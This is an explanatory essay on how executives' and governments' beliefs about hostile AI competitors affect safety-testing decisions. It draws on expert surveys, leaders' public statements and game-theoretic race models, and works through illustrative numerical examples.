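# How fear of a powerful, hostile competitor affects safety decisions in AI

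## What does it mean to see a competitor as an existential threat?

Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their speed by saying that if they slowed down, a rival would overtake them and they could never make up the loss. This argument describes a perceived existential competitive threat, which is a decision-maker's belief that a competitor is able and willing to inflict a loss from which the organisation or state could not recover. The competitor is usually another firm or country, though leaders can hold the same belief about people inside their own organisation. The belief matters because the people who hold it also decide how long to test a system, how much to spend on safeguards and when to stop.

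Many specialists regard competition of this kind as dangerous in itself. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. Competition between developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. The panel gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if existing practices continued. These are opinions from late 2025 with no track record, and "catastrophic" could mean damage of just over 100 billion dollars, which a large state would survive.

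### One decision and four beliefs

Suppose a laboratory has just finished training a new model, and its safety team asks for two more months of testing. Its executives have heard that a rival will soon release a comparable model, and they want to release theirs first. They face the speed-safety trade-off, the choice of whether to use time and resources to advance faster or to lower the chance of harm.

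The trade-off exists only if the extra time improves safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this point about proposals to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Caution can also give a firm some advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, after which other companies took an interest in the same practices. Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and he grants that commercial pressure against caution is very real.

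Whether the executives should wait depends on four beliefs about the rival: that it can build such a model, that it is close enough for a two-month delay to determine who comes first, that it is hostile enough to do serious harm if it wins, and that its victory would be irreversible.

An invented example shows how the four beliefs combine. Suppose a disaster caused by the laboratory's own model counts as 100 points of harm. The model has a 5 percent chance of causing one if released now and a 2 percent chance if tested first, so waiting prevents 3 points of expected harm. Waiting also adds expected harm, which is the product of the four beliefs. Suppose the executives put capability at 80 percent and closeness at 25 percent, consider the rival's victory half as bad as a disaster (50 points), and see an 80 percent chance that they could never recover from it. Counting only permanent losses,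 waiting then adds 8 points of expected harm. That is more than the 3 points it prevents, so on these figures they should release the model now. The table changes one belief at a time.

| Belief | First estimate | Revised estimate | Cost of waiting after the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable: the rival can build such a model | 80% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Close: a capable rival would use the two months to finish first | 25% | 5% | 1.6 points |
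| Hostile: harm of its victory, as a share of a disaster | 50% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| Irreversible: the laboratory could never recover | 80% | 20% | 2.0 points |

Each revision brings the loss from waiting below the 3 points that testing saves, which reverses the decision. Small errors can also reverse it if they are all in the same direction. If the executives had set each belief only 30 percent too high, the true loss from waiting would be 2.8 points, and they should have tested.

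A rival gives no reason to hurry if it is a year behind, or so far ahead that releasing today would not catch it. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. Evenly matched countries, he said, would have "no options", since each would have to fear both domination by the other and the other's unsafe systems. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was still saying that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. Formal race models account for how closeness and enmity interact. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that enmity between teams can raise the danger, and *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) varies enmity separately from the rivals' relative knowledge.

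Real statements about rivals seldom assert all four beliefs equally strongly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories as talented but short of chips, puts American systems "at least several months ahead", and predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will use frontier AI for repression and military advantage. It is more guarded about irreversibility, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed no such reservation in September 2026, when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Someone who accepts Anthropic's view that the contest will continue should put a lower figure in the last row of the table than someone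 who accepts Bessent's view.

The evidence on that last belief is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could use its lead to gain lasting dominance. Some writers think that state could take over the world. The political scientist James Fearon replies that opponents could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even such a system would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to erode any lead. This belief does the most to make a threat existential, but it is also the hardest to check because nobody has yet built such a system.

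### Whose survival?

An existential threat can be a threat to a company, a state or humanity. A company that loses to a competitor may go bankrupt or be bought, while its staff and technology carry on elsewhere. A state may lose its ability to defend itself or to refuse another state's demands. Humanity could go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. A risk worth taking to save humanity may be indefensible if taken to save a company.

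Leaders move between these levels quickly, sometimes within a paragraph. In his September essay, Amodei argues that coordinated pacing (deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve) would greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That covers humanity, the company and the country. A leader can honestly care about all of them, but evidence of a threat to one is not evidence of a threat to another. If one American laboratory overtakes another, the loser may never recover, but the American position against China changes little. The remedies differ too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a single law can bind all the Western companies, while nothing comparable binds the United States and China.

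A company's leaders can link threats to their firm with threats to humanity by arguing that the world is safer with their firm in the lead. Amodei argues roughly that a careful leading company pulls others towards better practice more strongly than a careful follower could. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument may be right, but it implies that every commercial setback for the firm endangers humanity, and any firm that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use it. It needs separate evidence that the firm's lead has made others safer.

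### Justified responses, traps and overreactions

When outsiders see a laboratory skip its safety tests, the laboratory may be responding justifiably to a real threat, caught in a collective action problem, or overreacting.

A justified response need not involve extra danger. In September 2026 US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American systems. A laboratory that moves engineers from product work to detecting bulk copying is responding to a specific, documented threat without changing its tests. Releasing early can also be justified if the figures of 8 points against 3 were the best estimates available and no better option existed. One alternative is a limited release, as when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026 without releasing it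 generally. If a limited release would protect most of the laboratory's position, the executives can't justify a full release just by showing that it is better than releasing nothing for two months.

"Justified" here means justified by the decision-maker's own goals, which is a low bar. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that rational actors in an existential struggle may prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of losing a war. That preference is consistent with expected-value reasoning for anyone who thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. The billions of people who would face the same risk but don't hold that view have good reason to object, even though the choice is not an overreaction by the decision-maker's standard.

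A collective trap is a situation in which each party's choice is reasonable for itself, yet all end up worse off by their own standards. Two laboratories would be in such a trap if both faced the figures in the table and an accident with either model would harm both. Each would reduce its expected harm by 3 points by testing but lose 8 points by falling behind, so each releases its model untested. Neither gains on the other, and each now faces 10 points of expected harm, compared with 4 if both had tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this outcome among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows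 for safety slowdown* explains their reasoning that a laboratory that slowed alone would risk "commercial, strategic and technological defeat".

Some behavioural evidence suggests that people take such risks without misjudging them. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The study concludes that unsafe choices may arise because competition changes what a risk is worth, not only because people underestimate it. However, the game was simplified, and participants had far less at stake than an executive has.

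An overreaction is a choice riskier than the decision-maker's own goals justify, given the evidence available at the time. Suppose the executives act on a rumour that the rival will launch within weeks, while a report from their own analysts shows that it lacks the chips to finish before next year. They should then put closeness at 5 percent. At that figure, waiting would lose them 1.6 points, and the early release is an overreaction. A mistaken belief becomes an overreaction in this sense only when someone takes an unjustified risk because of it. When Amodei said that people were "way overreacting" to DeepSeek, he was describing the mistaken belief that its low costs were a sudden break, when costs had already been falling about fourfold a year.

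Accurate information can correct an overreaction, but two laboratories that already understand the trap they are in need a rule or agreement that binds both. The two problems can also make each other worse, since leaders who misjudge a rival may provoke it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting on the race. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes both Bessent's claim that "China won't pause" and a remark by Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank: "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Gao gave this as the reason for China's own push to lead. Each side can quote the other man's statement as a reason to hurry.

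### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

What happens after the release is limited evidence of whether the executives decided well. On the figures above, a laboratory has a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it skips its tests and a 98 percent chance if it runs them, so a quiet year is almost no evidence that skipping them was sound. A disaster is better evidence, though weaker than it will seem to investigators. Testing lowers the chance of disaster only from 5 percent to 2 percent, so it would not have prevented two of every five disasters that follow an untested release. And if the threat was real and large, the release may have been the right choice despite the disaster.

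The same goes for the fear itself. The executives may have had good reason to expect the rival's project to succeed even if it collapses a month later, and waiting may have been the better bet even if the laboratory waits and the rival wins. Outcomes become informative over many similar decisions, where 5 disasters in 100 begin to look different from 2, but the most important decisions here are few and unlike one another.

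### Four checks for a case

A real case therefore has to be judged on what people knew and did at the time. This means checking whether anyone recorded the belief that the competitor was an existential threat, whether the evidence available then supported it, whether the decision changed after the belief formed, and what else could explain the change.

A memo or email written before the decision is better evidence than a memoir, because people who took a large risk have a motive to remember the threat as large. Speeches from the time can also mislead, because they are meant to influence an audience. The Straits Times article suggests that Bessent's warning was aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race with China probably believe in it, and that others may be inflating the threat deliberately. A speech is therefore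 better evidence of what a leader wanted others to believe than of what he believed himself.

The accuracy of each of the four component beliefs should be assessed separately, since a leader can be right about a rival's strength and wrong about its intentions. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Both could be right, because a government can want to lead in AI without staking everything on superintelligence. Only evidence that the decision-maker had or could easily have obtained should count for or against the belief.

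*The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that when competitors announce breakthroughs, firms often cut short the safety evaluations they had planned. To confirm this in a particular case, a researcher needs to compare the test schedule from before the announcement with the one the firm followed. If the firm had already planned two weeks of testing and ran two weeks, fear of the competitor did not shorten the testing, even if executives were alarmed.

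Even a change that comes at the right moment may have another cause. Tests sometimes finish early, customers set deadlines, and investors want revenue even when no one's survival is in doubt. Financial motives can also explain caution, or at least a public display of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing a public offering of its shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Comparing decisions within the same organisation can help separate these explanations. If a laboratory cuts testing just as sharply on products where it has no serious rival, fear of a rival cannot explain much of the change.

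## How do beliefs about a rival change the trade-off between speed and safety?

The laboratory's executives treated their rival's plans as fixed when they weighed two more months of testing. A real rival also decides how much to test, based partly on what it expects the executives to do. Race models use game theory to work out what each side would choose given these expectations. Researchers can use them to isolate one belief at a time and calculate how far it alone would push a reasonable decision-maker towards risk. The models are too simple to forecast what a given company will do, and only experiments can show whether people behave as the models assume.

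### Trading safety for performance

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the best performance wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

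A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If a leader with capability 1.5 and a follower with capability 1.2 both choose a safety level of 0.9, the leader wins by 0.6 to 0.3. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.6, for a payoff of nearly 0.6. Letting the leader win would give it 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is enmity, so overtaking is better once e exceeds one third.

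If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can anticipate this and lower its own safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking. When the leader's safety is s, the follower must drop to s − 0.3 to win. Its payoff is then s − 0.3, compared with (1 − e) × s if it loses, where e is enmity. The two are equal when s = 0.3/e. The leader's safety is therefore 0.6 at enmity 0.5 and 0.3 at enmity 1, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster in the second case. The leader still wins in both cases. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

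The result is different if each team knows only its own capability, and that any rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so they stay fairly safe, while weak teams gamble. With n teams, one with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (full safety). At enmity 1, the leader in the example would choose 0.75 against a single unknown rival. It would lower its safety to 0.3 if it learned that the rival's capability was 1.2, and raise it to 1 if it learned that the rival's capability was only 0.2.

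In a third version, the teams do not even know their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each team has a 1/n chance of winning. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1.

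The formulas give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have.

| Teams | Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
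| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Raising the maximum capability does make it safer, because teams then differ more in skill and the performance gained by cutting corners, at most 1 point, matters less. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. For example, at a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions and a weak team seldom beats four others.

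In the model, safety is always highest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this realistic in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there. The assumption is less natural for companies that can compare their released models on common tests. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's varies, as the first and third rows of the table show, so the model does not support a general argument for secrecy.

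### An exaggerated belief about hostility

In this model, enmity is a fixed preference that every team shares and knows about. In practice, much of it is a belief about how bad a rival's victory would be, which depends on what the rival would do after winning. An invented example shows what happens when a decision-maker gets that belief wrong.

A laboratory can follow a careful plan, which wins 40 percent of the time and is 90 percent safe, or a fast plan, which wins 70 percent of the time and is 60 percent safe. Its rival is 80 percent safe. The laboratory's payoff is

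p × s + (1 − p) × 0.8 × (1 − e)

where p is its chance of winning and s is its own safety. The first term is the value of winning safely, and the second is the value to the laboratory of a safe victory by its rival.

| Enmity | Payoff of careful plan | Payoff of fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.660 |
| 0.6 | 0.552 | 0.516 |
| 0.75 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.9 | 0.408 | 0.444 |

The fast plan becomes the better one above an enmity of 0.75. Suppose the evidence supports a figure of 0.6, but the executives believe it is 0.9. They choose the fast plan, and the chance of a disaster caused by either side rises from 16 to 34 percent, even though the rival is no more capable, hostile or reckless than before. This is an overreaction, since the evidence favoured the careful plan.

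When the true enmity is 0.6, misjudging the rival's hostility lowers the laboratory's payoff by only 0.036. Someone who does not care which side wins loses 0.18, five times as much. The laboratory therefore has a fairly weak incentive to check its estimate, even though the error more than doubles the danger to everyone.

Believing that a rival is unsafe favors the fast plan, just as believing that it is hostile does. On these figures, the fast plan is better whenever the rival's safety multiplied by (1 − e) is below 0.2. With enmity at 0.6, the executives would switch to the fast plan if they thought the rival less than 50 percent safe. They would also switch if they made two smaller errors that both favor speed, putting the rival's safety at 65 percent and enmity at 0.7. A company convinced that it is the responsible one in its industry may easily make both errors.

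The choice also depends on how much speed improves the chance of winning. Even at enmity 1, where only the laboratory's own safe victory counts, the fast plan is better than the careful one only if the laboratory would win more than 60 percent of the time with it. Executives who overestimate how much cutting corners improves their chance of winning may take the risk even if they don't exaggerate the rival's character.

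### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best-performing team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 50 percent chance of winning when m is 0, 73 percent when m is 5 and 88 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain, as in the older model.

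Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each bit of safety a state gives up improves its odds of winning more. When states know only their own capability, or not even that, any risk above zero rises with decisiveness. When both capabilities are public, the proof shows only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost by luck. Simulations of that case show risk rising sharply with decisiveness, then falling slightly once m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 20.

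Leaders also have to estimate how decisive the race will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add risk. They also suggest that later research could consider a state that thinks the race is indecisive but cuts corners anyway because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive. Correcting the first state's view of the technology would not remove that danger.

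Decisiveness also determines whether learning a rival's capability calms a race or intensifies it. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the follower is unlikely to catch up and the leader knows it. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a less decisive race, a close rival gives states less reason to cut safety, and public knowledge discourages weak states that would otherwise gamble. In simulations with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the balance between these effects changes at a decisiveness of 6. That threshold is specific to those settings, and nobody has measured the decisiveness of a real AI race.

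Overestimating a rival's capability can lead a state to invest too much in its own, raising the risk above what full information would produce. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit this point to earlier work by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In the first example, a leader at enmity 1 that mistakes a rival with capability 0.2 for one with 1.2 would cut its safety from 1 to 0.3, because the distant rival now looks close. But a follower that overestimates the leader may conclude that it cannot win and drop out.

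A competitor that is behind will drop out only if it is sure how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. The United States wrongly believed it was behind, but the Soviets offered no proof, and the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. The case fits the model, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, and the size of an arsenal doesn't directly measure how much safety anyone gave up.

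*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a later model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that closer races are not always more dangerous. In this model, states can wait until they have learned how to make a technology safer. When hostility is moderate, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. When hostility is high and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, the follower takes the risk of using technology before it knows how to use it safely, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. On these assumptions, keeping a hostile rival slightly behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up. Armstrong and colleagues could not find this effect because the teams in their model race once and cannot wait.

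The first two race models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. The larger the loser's share of the responsibility for safety, the riskier the race. Suppose the two sides share it equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. Each then chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if the winner alone mattered, unless that level would have been the maximum. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care, and the other side's carelessness makes that care less worthwhile.

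The belief that a rival is reckless can be self-fulfilling. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a race between a democracy and an autocracy, and assume that autocracies care less about disasters. The autocracy cuts corners, and the democracy responds by choosing less safety than it would against another democracy. A democracy that wrongly believed its rival cared less about disasters would have the same reason to lower its own standards.

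### Companies racing for a prize

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that someone will build the technology, so they cannot show whether the racers would prefer that nobody build it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) address that question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for firms pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, firms put a larger share into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

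In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for firms when the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. This can be rational if staying out offers no protection. Suppose a firm expects to lose 10 if it builds AGI itself, 30 if a competitor does, and nothing if no one does. It would welcome a general halt, but if it is convinced that a competitor will go ahead, it prefers to get there first. The belief that someone else will certainly build AGI sustains this collective trap. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size.

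Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two incentives that these models combine: the contest for commercial leadership and the hazard externality, meaning that each laboratory bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

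A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan's formula for that threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. With Gan's figures the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month, measured as a reduction in accumulated hazard. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule that sets the same research effort for everyone, only impatience remains. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under the common rule.

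The contest's share of that difference depends on the order in which one removes the two incentives. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If one first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards provides only 39 percent of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the incentives multiply each other, since a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every private advantage of speed three times the weight. If the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent if the contest is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 44 percent.

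These percentages describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. The contest looks large partly because the model attributes to it whatever speed the other forces don't explain. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the racing risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

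The laboratories in Gan's model are not hostile to one another, but they can still fear losing, because π depends on how much a loser keeps. In the main scenario, the winner ends up worth four times as much as each loser. If the winner is worth only twice as much, with κ unchanged, laboratories devote 8 percent of their computing power to research and the risk is 49 percent. If the winner is worth ten times as much, they devote 95 percent, the maximum allowed, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Laboratories that came to believe losers would keep almost nothing would therefore race harder, even if their technology and intentions had not changed.

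In Gan's model, openness means publishing capability research, while in the models of states it means knowing how strong a rival is. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger its work added, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Knowing a rival's strength does not have that effect, because the rival keeps its advantage. In practice, laboratories publish late and omit details, and their research also reaches foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

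Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If only one laboratory adopts the rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Mandatory safety work also helps only partly. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the laboratories take more computing power from customers to speed up their capability research, and the risk is still 54 percent.

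## What happens when each side doubts that the other would ever stop?

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves little, because its rivals keep most of their speed. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and examine why coordination is so difficult. In their model, the difficulty depends on how quickly each side can see that the other has stopped (transparency) and how likely it thinks the other is to be willing to stop at all (trust).

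### A race that either side can leave

Two equal firms advance their technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also carries a risk of disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped, after which they keep earning money from what they have built.

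Suppose a month of progress raises a firm's own profit by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 4 percent. The monthly risk of disaster starts at 2 percent and grows by about a tenth each month. Until the risk reaches 8 percent, after about 14 months, a firm gains by continuing whatever its rival does. After that, it prefers to stop if its rival does too. If each firm can see the other's decisions immediately, neither goes past 14 months, because a firm that stops then knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. The firms would do better with a binding agreement to stop after about 7 months, when the risk reaches 4 percent, because progress by both raises each firm's profit by only 4 percent.

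This limit can fail when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it learns, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms are rational and each knows the other is, and disaster is certain in that equilibrium. If the delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may race past the limit for a while, but this extra racing shrinks as detection improves.

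### How much trust is enough?

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", though a competitor that sincerely believed the technology was safe would behave the same way.

Suppose the monthly risk has reached 10 percent and stays there, and firms discount future profits by 5 percent a month. The effects of progress on profit are still 8 and 4 percent. Putting these invented figures into the paper's formulas gives the following payoffs, in months of current profit.

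| | Rival stops | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| Firm races forever | 14.3 | 9.1 |

If both firms race, the payoff is 1/(0.05 + 0.10 − 0.08 + 0.04), or about 9.1. The denominator adds impatience, the risk of disaster and the rival's progress, which all reduce the value of future profits, and subtracts the firm's own progress, which raises it. The other payoffs leave out the terms that do not apply. If both firms stop, only impatience remains, so the payoff is 1/0.05, or 20.

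In a simpler version of the model, each firm chooses only once, without seeing the other's choice. Compared with racing, stopping leaves a firm 5.7 better off if its rival stops and 3.8 worse off if its rival races. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to stop.

A firm's executives can misjudge the probability that a rival would stop, just as they can misjudge its hostility. If the evidence supports 50 percent but they believe 30 percent, they will overreact by racing when they should have stopped. If the rival's executives make the same mistake, each firm ends up with 9.1 instead of 20. Neither is likely to discover the error, because a rival that races out of distrust looks just like one that would never stop.

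The executives may race even if they believe the rival is probably willing to stop. Suppose they see a 60 percent chance that it is willing, but expect a willing rival to stop only half the time because it doubts them. That leaves a 30 percent chance that the rival stops, which is too low for the executives to stop, so they race. The threshold also depends on the danger. If the monthly risk were 20 percent instead of 10, they would stop given only a 9 percent chance that the rival would.

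### Why more transparency can hurt before it helps

The full model also lets firms keep racing until they see that the rival has stopped, and then stop too. This is better for a firm than racing forever beside a stopped rival, so a firm needs more trust in its rival to stop at once. If news of a stop takes 25 months on average to reach the other firm, the threshold in the example rises from 40 to 51 percent.

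Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. When trust is low, the firms never stop racing in any equilibrium, and disaster results. When trust is intermediate, two rational firms may stop at the same moment, but they may also race forever because neither is willing to stop first. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first even if its rival will continue until the news arrives, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The maximum probability that they do is inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds cuts that maximum to a quarter.

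Faster news has opposite effects on the two ways of stopping. It makes going first safer, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it cheaper for a firm to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and a plan to stop together fails if both firms wait for confirmation. The paper's formulas give these thresholds for the example:

| Average delay before news of a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Two rational firms at 60% trust |
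|---|---|---|---|
| 25 months | 51% | No level is enough | May stop together or race forever |
| 10 months | 62% | 75% | Race forever |
| 5 months | 72% | 51% | At most 47% likely to race forever |
| 1 month | 91% | 31% | At most 9% likely to race forever |

At 60 percent trust, monitoring that cuts the delay from 25 months to 10 removes the firms' only chance of stopping, but monitoring that cuts it to 5 months gives them a better chance than they had at 25. In this example, even instant news would not help firms with trust below 26 percent.

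These results depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that news of a stop is always true, whereas a real laboratory might announce a halt and continue in secret. The second is that stopping removes all danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where technology that firms have already built remains dangerous after they stop. The growth of the risk would then matter more than its level. A severe but steady risk could not end the race, because firms would face it whether or not they stopped and would have less future profit to protect.

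### Models that rivals cannot see

A real company can also slow down for a while and then speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. In this model, pacing means keeping capability even with safety.

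Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability, progress affects profits as in the earlier example, and the monthly risk is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 2 percent, firms cannot sustain pacing, because each does better by racing. Between 2 and 4 percent, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 4 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a time. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed of capability, the two boundaries would fall to 1 and 2 percent, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. However, even in the pacing equilibrium, a leader that starts too far ahead of safety keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

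Companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. In an extension of the model, a rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that exceeds the common pace can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. This secrecy undermines pacing most when the risk is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a discount rate of 5 percent a month, pacing can continue with a lag of up to 20 months if the risk is 3 percent a month, 9 months if it is 2.5 percent, and less than 2 months if it is 2.1 percent.

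The extension probably understates the problem because it treats a hidden model as harmless until deployment. A company could lose control of a system it uses only internally.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside laboratories, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag. In this model, better information never makes pacing harder. Each firm knows that the other is rational and can respond to cheating by racing again. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm cannot reverse its own decision and may face a rival that never stops. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so firms might keep racing even if there were no lag.

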